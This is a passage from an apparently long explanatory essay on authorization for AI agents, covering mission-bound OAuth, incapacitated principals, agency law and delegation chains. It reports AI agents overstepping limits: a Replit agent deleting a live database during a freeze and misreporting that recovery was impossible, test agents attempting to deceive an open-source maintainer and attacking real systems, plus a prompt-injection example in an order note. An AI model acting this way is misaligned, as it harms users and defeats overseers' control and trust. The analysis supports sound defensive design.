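Some newer systems give each agent a trust budget that shrinks as the agent acts, and score how well each action fits the agent's stated objective. McGuinness considers this better than a timer, but cancelling a project does not use up the budget, and the agent's actions still fit the old objective. A client can include a purpose in a Rich Authorization Request, but only when it requests access. The Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol can signal services to re-evaluate access, but some system first has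 to detect that the task has ended and send the message.

A firm end time eventually stops ghost execution. If the shop's grant had ended at 6 p.m. with no renewal, the agent would have lost access half an hour after the ticket closed. Bucci and colleagues accept time limits as a practical control but argue that a grant should end when its justification does. A time limit may be enough for short, predictable jobs. McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, recommends using OAuth unchanged where the credential lasts as long as the task. Jobs of unknown length are harder, because a short limit interrupts useful work and a long one leaves time for ghost execution.

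### When the principal can't withdraw the grant

The engineer could have stopped her agent if she had remembered it. A woman who lives alone and has an agent that pays her bills and orders her shopping may be unable to stop it if she has a stroke. Her grant of authority remains valid, and there may be nobody else who can revoke it.

Bucci and colleagues designed subject agency state for such cases. Each of its five levels changes what the woman's agent may do.

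| State | Her situation | What happens to the agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | She is reachable and coherent | The agent follows her current instructions and accepts new ones |
| Temporarily unavailable | She is away for an expected period, such as a long flight | The agent continues under her earlier instructions |
| Impaired | She responds, but may not be able to confirm or change what she wants | The agent takes only actions she approved in advance for this state, and holds new instructions |
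| Unresponsive | Nobody can reach her | Authority passes to a fiduciary, a person designated to act in her interest |
| Permanently incapacitated | A qualified person has determined that she will not recover | The agent works under the designated person's authority, guided by the wishes she recorded earlier |

The system would automatically transfer authority to a fiduciary, following instructions that a person gave while she was well. It would also track the condition of everyone in a chain of delegation, since a human assistant who passes on her instructions can fall ill too. Authority may also need to pass to the person being cared for. For example, a parent's agent that helps care for a child should eventually take its instructions from the child.

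Bucci and colleagues argue that these cases are ordinary, noting that more than 55 million people in the United States are over 65. The need is greatest when the principal is an individual rather than an organization. If the shop's engineer has a stroke, her employer still holds the authority, and another administrator can revoke the agent's access.

### How the law ends a human agent's authority

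Courts and legislatures have had to decide what happens when a human delegate's principal dies or becomes incapable. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, summarises the common law in the United States. Under its rules:

- The principal's death ends the agent's actual authority once the agent has notice of the death.
- The principal's loss of capacity ends it once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable.
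- A change of circumstances ends it when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action.

The rule on changed circumstances comes closest to covering the case of the closed ticket. It works only if the delegate notices the change and works out what it implies.

The rule that authority ends with incapacity would defeat the purpose of someone who appoints a helper for when she can no longer manage. A power of attorney is a document that gives another person authority to act, and if it is durable, that authority survives her incapacity. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model law that many US states have adopted, a power of attorney is durable unless the document provides otherwise. Even a durable power ends when the principal dies or its purpose is accomplished. The Act generally protects people who act in good faith before they know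 the power has ended.

None of these events automatically ends an OAuth grant. An agent with a renewable token can keep working after the principal dies unless someone revokes the grant or closes the account. The woman with the bill-paying agent never chose to give it access that could outlast a durable power of attorney, which ends at the principal's death.

The Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent, so its rules don't apply directly to the software. Software designers could still copy some of its defaults, such as ending authority when the purpose it was given for is complete.

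### A separate record of the task

As a remedy, McGuinness proposes a mandate, a record modeled on a power of attorney and kept separately from the agent's credentials. He writes that a passport lets someone cross a border, while a power of attorney lets them act after crossing it. The mandate states the purpose of the authority, the conditions under which it remains valid and the events that end it, and it traces the authority back to a human decision.

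McGuinness's IETF draft turns the idea into an extension of OAuth and calls the record a mission. It works like this:

1. The agent submits a goal, the systems it expects to use, any limits and an expiry date, instead of a list of scopes.
2. The authorization server derives the specific permissions that the goal requires.
3. A person approves them. The server stores the goal and the permissions with a digital fingerprint of each, so that later changes are detectable.
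4. Each token carries some or all of those permissions and the mission's identifier.
5. The server refuses to issue or renew a token unless the mission is active.

In the draft's example, an agent reconciles a company's third-quarter invoices. It may read invoices issued from July to September and write accounting entries of up to $500. Its mission expires on 31 December, although each token lasts only five minutes. The person who approved the mission can revoke it by its identifier, without finding any of the tokens.

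The shop could therefore revoke the mission when the ticket closed at 5:30. The agent's next renewal would fail, and with five-minute tokens the agent would lose access by 5:35. The gateway could cut off access sooner by checking the mission's current state with the authorization server on each request, which the draft permits but does not require.

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a new protocol instead of an extension. It adds a person server, which the user chooses to represent her to the other systems. The agent sends this server a mission in ordinary prose, such as to plan and book a trip to Japan for two adults on a budget of about $5,000, and to propose an itinerary before booking. The user can question the agent or edit the text before she approves it. The server evaluates later token requests against the approved text and a log of its interactions with the agent.

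AAuth once lacked a clear place for such a record. In *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*, McGuinness withdraws his earlier criticism on this point because Hardt has since made missions part of the protocol. The table compares McGuinness's draft of July 2026 with Hardt's version of 25 September 2026.

| | McGuinness's OAuth extension | Hardt's AAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | A goal with named systems and limits, from which the server derives permissions | Prose, with optional lists of tools and services |
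| When a server checks the mission | Whenever it issues or renews a token | Whenever the agent asks the person server for a token under the mission |
| What ends the mission | Revocation or a required expiry date | The user accepts the agent's completion report, someone withdraws or replaces the mission, or an optional expiry date passes |
| States | Active, revoked, expired | Active, terminated |

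Neither draft requires a service to compare each request with the purpose. A service enforces the permissions in the token, and McGuinness leaves evaluating individual actions to a separate layer. Two of AAuth's five ways of reaching a service bypass the person server, so AAuth's missions cannot control access through those routes. Both drafts are individual proposals, not IETF standards. In *Mission Architecture on AAuth*, McGuinness describes both approaches as early-stage and warns that either may change materially.

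### Who declares the task over

The shop could connect its ticket system to the authorization server, so that closing a ticket ends the mission. Tickets are imperfect evidence, because people reopen them when a problem returns and leave them open after fixing it. But software can report that a ticket has closed, unlike the end of a board meeting, which McGuinness points out is not a system event.

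Hardt gives the decision to the user. When the agent has booked the trip to Japan, it reports the dates and the total cost, $4,180 in his example. The mission ends as completed only if she accepts the report. She can ask questions first, which protects her if the agent reports completion too early. If she ignores the message, the mission stays active, and it may have no expiry date. AAuth therefore relies on the user to respond when she already has her tickets and little reason to open another message.

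McGuinness's draft requires an expiry date so that no mission is endless. Its basic version has no "completed" state, so a job that finishes early keeps its authority until someone revokes the mission or the date arrives. An optional extension adds completion and the ability to suspend a mission.

Agents could safely do more to end their own access when they finish a task. Giving up access too soon causes a delay, but keeping it too long may cause damage, so a company can more readily trust an agent's claim that it has finished than its claim that it needs more time. Hardt's draft lists the agent among those who may withdraw a mission, but none of the three operations it defines for agents does so.

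But an agent can't report an event it hasn't learned about. In another of McGuinness's examples, a procurement officer has an agent looking for suppliers when the chief financial officer puts the programme on hold. The search is no longer needed, but the chief financial officer didn't delegate it and may not know that the agent exists. A mission record would help only if the company could find every mission that belonged to the programme.

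A task can also be on hold without being over. AAuth has no suspended state for this case, because the person server can't notify an agent that work has resumed, so the agent would have to keep asking whether it had. Hardt would instead end the mission and have the user approve a new one later.

### How precisely a purpose can be recorded

A system needs little more than an identifier and a current state to detect that a task is finished. The shop's ticket is either open or closed, whatever it is about. Judging whether an action serves an open task is much harder.

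McGuinness explicitly excludes that judgement from his draft. The agent reconciling invoices could read every third-quarter invoice to compile a marketing list, and each request would match the approved permissions. He also lets each authorization server derive permissions from a goal in its own way, so two servers could derive different permissions from the same stated goal.

Hardt keeps the purpose in prose because he doubts that different services can share a precise vocabulary for it. Under Rich Authorization Requests, a client and a service must agree on the fields for each kind of access, which he considers workable for one service but not for an unlimited number. He adds that User-Managed Access, an earlier attempt at sharing data across organisations, stalled because the parties couldn't agree on what permissions meant. He also thinks no fixed vocabulary can settle whether a $10,000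 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip.

The person server can refer such questions to the user or to an AI model that decides for her. This handles cases nobody foresaw, but the result depends on a reviewer who may not pay attention or may misread a vague instruction.

Tasks also change as the agent works. If the hotel in the approved itinerary is full, the agent submits an update proposing another one nearby. The server may accept it without asking the user, and then checks later requests against the original text and all accepted updates. A long series of small updates could turn the approved trip into a different one. Hardt calls for a new mission once the original description no longer fits, but that depends on the agent reporting its changes and on someone noticing how much the task has changed.

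Some purposes have no natural end. A request to "watch my account for fraud" could run for decades. McGuinness recommends giving an agent a separate mission for each concrete task rather than one broad mission for its whole life. For a permanent job like fraud monitoring, a company could set an expiry date and have someone confirm at each renewal that the work is still wanted.

### Judging a person's capacity from behaviour

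AAuth's person server can signal to the agent whether the server can currently reach the user, but a user who answers messages may still lack the capacity to manage her money. Bucci and colleagues propose inferring capacity from the user's behaviour. They report that working implementations can do this in real time, but they give no error rates.

When a user goes silent, software can't distinguish a stroke from a two-week trek without a phone signal unless she announced the trip. Unusual activity is also ambiguous, because someone who leaves her husband, sells the house and moves her savings may depart further from her habits than someone in the early stages of dementia.

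The law limits when others can infer that a person lacks capacity. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that an adult has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision alone is not enough to treat a person as unable to decide. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, if a power takes effect only when the principal becomes incapacitated and the document authorizes nobody to confirm an impairment, a physician or psychologist can do so in writing. The proposal from Bucci and colleagues also requires a qualified determination of permanent incapacity, but it lets software infer that a person is impaired or unresponsive.

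The proposal holds all new instructions from an impaired person and makes no exception for "stop". If the software wrongly judged a healthy woman to be impaired, she might be unable to dismiss her own agent. But accepting every "stop" is also risky, since a confused man could cancel the payments for his care.

Behavioural signals more easily justify a small, temporary precaution than a transfer of authority. After an unusual silence, an agent could contact someone the woman had named and delay large new payments for a day. Transferring her authority to another person has far greater consequences and should wait until someone has examined her. In the meantime, the agent could keep paying the regular bills she had already approved.

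## The assumption that the delegate will respect the purpose of a permission

An agent can misuse its authority even while its task is unfinished and its principal is in good health. A permission seldom includes a statement of its purpose, so companies have relied on the delegate to know that purpose and keep to it.

A delegate's capability is what it can technically do, its permission is what a grant allows, and the principal's intent is what she wants done. The table shows all three for the shop's agent, which has the `db.read` permission and a ticket about double charges.

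| Action | Can the agent do it? | Does its grant permit it? | Does the engineer want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read this morning's duplicate orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read one customer's purchases over five years | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete the duplicates with a token it finds in an unrelated file | Yes | No | No |
| Refund the customers who paid twice | No | No | Probably |

The gateway has no record of the ticket's purpose, so it would let the first three cases through. In the third, it receives a valid token and can't detect that nobody gave the agent that token, as happened at PocketOS.

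Bucci and Lu write that when the delegate is a person, rules, professional norms and personal accountability separate what the delegate can do from what they are authorized to do, and a delegate who is unsure can ask or decline. They write that automated systems act as far as the rules permit. This describes a backup job well, but language models can also ask or decline, so the dispute is about how far a principal can rely on them to do so.

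### What a delegate may reasonably assume

Under section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a human agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The scope of that authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the agent must interpret the phrase as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the circumstances and the agent's duty of loyalty.

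Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may therefore buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, even if the principal never mentioned it. In another of the casebook's examples, Paul hires Adam to sign contracts for some first-edition gaming books. The seller, who bullied Paul at school, slips in a clause that sends any claim about the bullying to private arbitration. Adam has authority to sign a contract for the books but not this one, because no reasonable person would think Paul wanted to give up an unrelated right. The example is based on *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), in which a tax and estate planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement included in a hospital admission form. The court held that he had no authority to sign it.

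An OAuth scope could fail in both examples. A driver with only a "deliver package" scope would be unable to buy fuel, while a buyer with a "sign contracts" scope could sign away the claim.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies agency law and the economics of delegation to AI. He notes that principals sometimes leave instructions vague on purpose because they expect the agent to be better placed to decide later. In some circumstances, the agent must then ask the principal for clarification. He borrows an example from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which site to use, which customers to approach or how to market to them. An agent with a payment token would have permission to use many methods that its user would reject.

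A court can apply the reasonableness test because it hears afterwards what the principal said and what the agent knew, whereas a gateway must allow or deny a request within milliseconds, based only on the request and its token. Companies could accept that difference while they trusted the people who held the tokens.

### Restraints with no counterpart in software

An employee with both the access and the formal authority to do something may still hold back because it would be improper in the circumstances. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that such restraint helped make it tolerable to give people broad discretion. Supervision, professional obligations, and the prospect of losing money, a job or a reputation supported this restraint.

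Some of these controls carry over to software. A rule that two people must share a task can become a requirement for independent approval, and a written procedure can become a policy that a program enforces. Professional responsibility and concern for a career have no straightforward equivalent. Shajari adds that a company can't assume an agent will recognise an exceptional situation and limit itself, as a trusted employee might. The argument is plausible, but the paper tests a gateway for trading orders and does not measure how much harm employees' restraint used to prevent.

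Kolt reaches a similar conclusion by examining the usual ways of controlling a delegate. Incentives such as tying a manager's pay to profits or threatening a dishonest broker with a fine work because people care about money, which an AI agent does not do by default. Developers could try to make an agent want money for itself, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. Kolt also thinks incentives address the wrong fault. They discourage disloyalty, which is often how human agents cause harm, but AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, as when a customer service agent gives wrong information about a company's policies.

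Monitoring also suits AI agents poorly. They work quickly, and some of what they do, such as deciding how to run an online store, is hard to judge even afterwards. A second AI agent could watch the first, but it may have the same weaknesses. Monitoring only identifies misconduct, and the usual penalties have little effect on software. A principal can shut an agent down, but that may be expensive if important work depends on it.

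Bucci and colleagues point out that only the person or institution behind an agent can be penalised, so they want every action to be traceable to whoever authorised it. A developer that fears lawsuits or bad publicity has reason to build a more careful agent. But that pressure applies before release or after an accident, whereas an employee fears dismissal while she is deciding whether to act.

AI agents' lack of human motives also removes some dangers. Much of agency law exists because human agents enrich themselves at their principals' expense, and in early 2025 Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But he warns that the companies that build them do have their own interests, and that an agent may serve its developer when it should serve its user.

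### A code freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. The agent deleted the live database despite a "code and action freeze", which meant that nothing in the live system should change. According to Fortune (2025), which relied largely on Lemkin's social media posts, the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

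The instruction was unambiguous. Lemkin had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval, and under section 2.02 no human contractor could have claimed authority for the deletion. But the freeze left the agent with access to the live database. A team of people can run a freeze the same way, with everyone keeping their access and agreeing not to use it, and this works as long as they keep the agreement.

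When Lemkin questioned the agent, its answers described panic and a "catastrophic failure". These answers are weak evidence of what caused the deletion, since a language model can produce a fluent explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also told him that restoring the data would not work, but he then recovered it himself. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it. Kolt notes that a human agent has a legal duty to make a reasonable effort to inform the principal of facts that matter.

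Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones to prevent such deletions "categorically" (Masad, quoted in NDTV, 2025). It also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. The separation keeps live data out of the agent's reach even if the agent ignores another freeze.

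### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The Replit case involved one agent and is more than a year old. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since published results from tests of newer models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across seven models. The agents had to complete a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, inside a network AISI had built for the test. They had internet access so that they could find and use their own tools (Shivam, 2026, *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*).

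In 10 of the runs, or about 8%, an agent used that access to act against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 |
| The other five models | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Willison quotes AISI's conclusion that the attempts failed and that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody was harmed. AISI staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

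The internet access had a purpose, but the connection didn't enforce it. AISI stresses that nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone and that the deception arose as it pursued the task. The agent pursued its assigned goal by means that the people who set the goal had not approved. This fits neither of the faults Kolt describes, because the agent wasn't incompetent and nothing suggests it was enriching itself.

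The count does not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as "deliberately permissive", with some safety filters switched off so that researchers could measure what the models might do if an attacker used them. The task was to break into something. AISI is also unsure how far the agent believed it was still inside a fictional test, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The difference between 17 and 2 is also hard to interpret because the figures count actions, not runs, and one persistent agent can take many actions.

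### The confused deputy

In both cases the agent went beyond its principal's wishes on its own, but a delegate can also misuse its authority because a third party has misled it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened to an ordinary program.

The program was a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run, and many customers shared the computer it ran on. The compiler had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records with its output.

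Hardy describes a customer who had no permission to write to a billing file but named it as the output file for a compiler, which then overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked only the compiler's permission. The operators had granted that permission so the compiler could keep statistics, but it covered the whole directory. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy because it holds authority from one party and mistakenly uses it on behalf of another. His remedy is for the customer to pass the compiler a permission to write to the output file along with its name. The compiler would then write with the customer's authority, which did not cover the billing file.

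Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an agent will read. Bucci and colleagues describe it as the same problem in a new form. Suppose a customer writes in an order's delivery note that the summary of any investigation should include other customers' addresses. The customer can't read the database, but the engineer's agent can, and it reads the note while looking for duplicates. If the model follows the note, the gateway receives a valid token and a permitted query, so no access control has failed.

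Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to an AI agent. The compiler received the file name separately, so a designer could attach the customer's permission to it. A language model receives both the engineer's request and the delivery note as text, and it has no fully reliable way to track whose authority each sentence carries. Part of the remedy still works, because an agent that can't read addresses can't disclose them. The 1988 case also supports the view that unattended software has always had these problems, since the compiler followed fixed instructions and no language model was involved. But an attacker could mislead the compiler only through the file name, while almost anything an agent reads might mislead it.

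### Whether training can supply the restraint

Developers can train a model to ask when it is unsure and to refuse when an action seems wrong. Kolt discusses proposals for "humble" agents, which treat their principal's goals as uncertain and so are more likely to ask for clarification. If this worked well enough, the model would supply some of the judgement that companies used to get from people.

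There is evidence of progress. Claude Code already stops to ask more often on complex tasks, and Anthropic's newest models rarely follow planted instructions, even without an automated reviewer. Anthropic also reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Help Net Security describes how each model responded to signs that its target was real:

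- Opus 4.7, the oldest, identified the systems as real and continued the attack.
- Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet, then reasoned its way back to the belief that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model, the newest, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

The order of the incidents is encouraging, but three incidents can't establish a trend. The large number of runs isn't evidence of restraint either, since most of them presumably gave the model no way out. Newer models also aren't always more restrained. Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7 but took nearly all of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, although some safety filters were off.

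The usual objection to proposals for better training is that training gives a model a disposition, not an enforced limit. Bucci and colleagues call authorization without enforcement "advisory", and a model's tendency to refuse is advisory in the same sense, because nothing outside the model stops the action if it fails. Small failure rates also add up. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, planted instructions succeeded against the newest Claude models an average of 0.09% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists a text once will probably resist it again, but an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the calculation suggests. The number of attempts matters much less when there is an enforced limit, such as a token that can't reach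 the payment system.

An agent's disposition can also change while its permissions stay the same. When a provider replaces the model behind an agent, the agent's access tokens usually stay valid, so a principal who trusted the old model's caution has in effect delegated to the new model. Shajari lists updates to an agent's model, instructions and memory among the changes that may call for a new decision about its authority.

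However, enforced limits can fail too. Anthropic's test environment was supposed to have no internet connection. When that limit failed, the model's own restraint was the only safeguard left in the three incidents, and it worked in one of them, but late. This is a good reason to train models for restraint in addition to setting firm limits.

Even a limit that works properly can't fully protect the user, because an agent needs some freedom to be useful. Replit's separation of databases keeps the live data safe however the agent interprets a freeze. But the agent has to be able to change the development copy, so the user still depends on the agent to understand what she wants done there.

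## The assumption that one step separates the person from the action

Lemkin at least knew which agent had access to his database. But when one agent hands part of its work to a second, and the second hands part of that to a third, the principal may depend on software she has never heard of.

A hop is one transfer of authority from one party to another. OAuth usually involves a single hop, in which one person authorises one application to use one service. Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several hops.

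Programs called each other in chains long before AI agents existed. One click in an online shop may send a request through a stock service to a warehouse database. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, that the code in such systems fixes which program calls which. An administrator can therefore set the permissions for each link in advance. But agents choose what to call as they work, so nobody can know the whole chain beforehand.

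### One request, three agents

Suppose the shop's engineer gives her incident agent another ticket about double charges. The agent can search the orders, but the answer seems to be in the payment records, so it asks a payments agent, which the finance department installed last year, to look for duplicates. The payments agent asks a lookup agent to fetch one day's transactions.

| Agent | Instruction it receives | Permissions in its token |
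|---|---|---|
| Incident agent | Find out why customers paid twice | `db.read` and `payments.read` |
| Payments agent | Look for duplicate charges on 4 May | `payments.read` |
| Lookup agent | Fetch the transactions for 4 May | `payments.read` |

The authority narrows at the first handover but not at the second, because the scope `payments.read` cannot specify a date. The lookup agent then mistakenly downloads a whole year of transactions. How much the shop can learn from the log depends on how the agents passed on the engineer's authority.

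| How the lookup agent gets access | Who appears to have downloaded the year |
|---|---|
| The other agents forward the incident agent's token | The engineer, through the incident agent |
| It receives a token that impersonates the engineer | The engineer |
| It uses its own service account | The lookup agent, with no sign of whom it was working for |
| It receives a delegation token | The lookup agent, acting for the engineer |

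### Impersonation and delegation

The difference between the second and fourth rows comes from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues published in 2020. When one party impersonates another, a service that receives the token cannot tell them apart. Under delegation, the acting party keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both parties.

An impersonation token can cover as little as a single operation, while a delegation token can cover everything the user may do. Under impersonation, though, the service loses information about who is acting, which can matter both before and after something goes wrong.

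*AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that logs in to a medical portal with a physician's credentials. The portal gives it the patient's whole file, including a video with a specialist's spoken comments. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the rest of the file. If the portal had identified the user as a text-only agent, it could have prompted a person to watch the video.

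Many companies could not record the difference today. In a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right.

### What the actor claim records

Token Exchange lets a program trade one token for another before it calls the next service. The lookup agent would use it like this:

1. The payments agent sends its request, together with a token that names the engineer as the user.
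2. The lookup agent sends that token to the authorization server, adds a second token that proves its own identity, and names the service it wants to reach.
3. The server checks both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token.
4. The lookup agent presents the new token to the payment records service.

If the lookup agent leaves out the second token in step 2, the server can issue only an impersonation token. Even when it receives both, the server decides whether the new token will name both parties. If it does, the relevant part looks like this:

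```
"sub": "engineer",
"scope": "payments.read",
"act": { "sub": "lookup-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "incident-agent" } } }
```

The first line names the user. The `act` field, called the actor claim, names the party now acting for her, and each `act` nested inside it names an earlier actor, so an auditor can read the chain from the lookup agent back to the engineer.

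The payment records service isn't allowed to base its decision on most of that chain, because Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only" and exclude them from access control. Even if the shop discovers that the incident agent is following an attacker's instructions, a service that complies with the standard can't use the agent's presence in the chain as a reason to refuse the request.

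The standard also doesn't require each new token to be narrower than the last, and some requests produce more access than the agent needs. Suppose an agent must read the order database and delete entries from a test copy. If it requests one token covering both databases and both operations, and the server issues it, the token would also let the agent delete from the order database. Jones and colleagues advise clients to be careful about how many services they name in a request.

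An optional field, `may_act`, names a party allowed to act for the user, and the authorization server can check it before exchanging one token for another. But the exchange creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so revoking the old one does not by default revoke the new one.

Even an accurate entry may be vague. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish an agent's configuration from a particular running copy, and note that thousands of copies may run at once. The name `lookup-agent` might refer to any of them.

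Several drafts submitted to the IETF try to make the history more reliable. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) adds a signed receipt for each hop, showing which server recorded it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and offers a version in which each agent signs its own step. Without the agents' signatures, the last service has to trust the authorization server's account of the earlier hops.

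Prasad and colleagues also let the server hide part of the chain from the next recipient, because a bank may not want every company in a payment pipeline to see all the others. They keep parallel branches in separate tokens, so if the incident agent had consulted five agents at once, an auditor would have to combine several tokens to see everything that followed from the ticket.

### Tokens that can only lose authority

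Some token formats build attenuation into the token. The best known is the macaroon, which researchers, most of them at Google, introduced in 2014. Whoever holds a macaroon can add restrictions to it but cannot remove any.

The format relies on a keyed hash function, written *H* here. It turns a key and a piece of text into a short code that anyone with the key can compute, but from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. Suppose the payment records service holds a secret key *K* and gives the incident agent a macaroon for reading payments:

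- The service computes *s₀ = H(K, token identifier)*.
- The incident agent adds a date and computes *s₁ = H(s₀, "only 4 May")*.
- The payments agent adds a deadline and computes *s₂ = H(s₁, "only before 3 p.m.")*.

The lookup agent receives the identifier, both restrictions and *s₂*, but neither of the earlier codes. When it makes a request, the service recomputes the codes from *K* and checks that the result matches *s₂* and that the request meets both restrictions. A request for 3 May fails. If the lookup agent deletes the date from the token, the codes no longer match, and it can't compute the correct code without *s₀*. If it adds "only 3 May", no request can meet both date restrictions, so the token permits nothing.

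This would have prevented the year-long download, provided that one of the agents had thought to add the date.

Biscuit works similarly but uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without holding a secret that would also let it create one. In UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network), each party signs its own delegation and names the recipient, so the chain shows who passed authority to whom. A plain macaroon doesn't show this because nothing in it identifies who added a restriction. Token Exchange, by contrast, can record everyone who took part without narrowing anyone's authority.

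None of these formats can verify that a restriction is correct. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that choose permissions by comparing their meaning with the wording of the task, then use cryptography to stop later agents from widening those permissions. If "4/5" means 4 May but the first agent reads it as 5 April, the cryptography restricts every later agent to the wrong date.

Tokens also don't limit what agents tell each other. The incident agent could paste customers' addresses into its message to the payments agent, which would then have them despite lacking permission to read the order database. Zhou and Zhang treat passing on information as a separate decision, because permission to read a document does not include permission to share it.

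### Asking a server or narrowing offline

With Token Exchange, an agent has to contact the authorization server at every hop. South notes that this keeps policy in one place and makes revocation simpler, but adds delay. An agent that holds a macaroon or a Biscuit can narrow the token's permissions without contacting a server.

The delay is often too small to matter. If an exchange takes 50 milliseconds, two add a tenth of a second to a chain of agents that may each spend several seconds generating text. The delay becomes noticeable when an agent hands out 2,000 small tasks one after another, because the exchanges add 100 seconds. Offline narrowing has a stronger advantage when the server is down or the agents belong to companies that share no server.

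A central server can also apply rules that did not exist when the chain began. If the shop bans the lookup agent at noon, the server can refuse the agent's next exchange. An offline token carries only the restrictions someone has already put in it, and the shop may not know the lookup agent has a copy.

South considers revocation down a chain of offline tokens largely unsolved. The shop can revoke all the macaroons in the example at once, because they descend from one identifier and the payment records service can disable every copy by rejecting it. It is harder to cut off the lookup agent while the payments agent continues, or to notify many separate services that check tokens on their own.

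Delegation chains can also meet at one agent. The payments agent may work for the engineer and an accountant at the same time, and ending the engineer's delegation should not interrupt its work for the accountant. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that stores delegations as a graph. When someone withdraws one link, an agent keeps its access as long as another valid path reaches it.

### Tying the chain to a person

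South and colleagues propose what they call authenticated delegation. A service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has granted the permissions the agent is using. Their design adds two tokens to the one that already identifies a user:

| Token | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| User ID token | Who the person is |
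| Agent ID token | Which agent this is, and what it can and cannot do |
| Delegation token | That this person authorised this agent, and within what limits |

The person signs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there and issues the delegation token. Any service can then check the token with the provider. In one example, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settle a patient's claim. Without such checks, a criminal's agent could pose as the hospital and submit false claims.

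The proposal is a position paper whose main text reports no test of the design. South and colleagues acknowledge that the design could require people to sign in repeatedly and would give identity providers a detailed view of what everyone's agents do. The paper also deals mainly with the link between a person and an agent, and less with what happens further down a chain of agents.

Ibrahim and Li deal with longer chains. They store people, agents, delegations and resources as a graph and check it at every request. Under their rules, an agent may use a permission on a resource only if there is a person for whom all of the following hold:

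- The person has that permission on that resource.
- An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from the person to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the resource.

In one example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which authorizes one agent to read a design document and another to change the code. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the document to push the code to the live system. The reading agent may accept the instruction, but it isn't authorized to change the code. The planning agent could still pass the instruction to the agent that is, so the protection depends on keeping the two jobs separate.

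Ibrahim and Li prove that their rules never authorise an agent without such a person, as long as the organisation's existing permissions meet six conditions. The proof guarantees that some permitted person stands at the start of a chain, but not that the agent is working for that person now, which matters when several people share an agent. If the accountant may read salaries and the engineer may not, an agent that serves both could pass the check while answering the engineer. Giving each user a separate agent identity would avoid this.

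The experiments measured speed on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds even in the largest Google Drive case, which had 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, because a few checks were slow. The chains had at most two further hops after the first agent, and nobody attacked the system, so the results show that the checks are fast enough to be practical but not how much misuse they would stop.

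### The legal rule on sub-delegation

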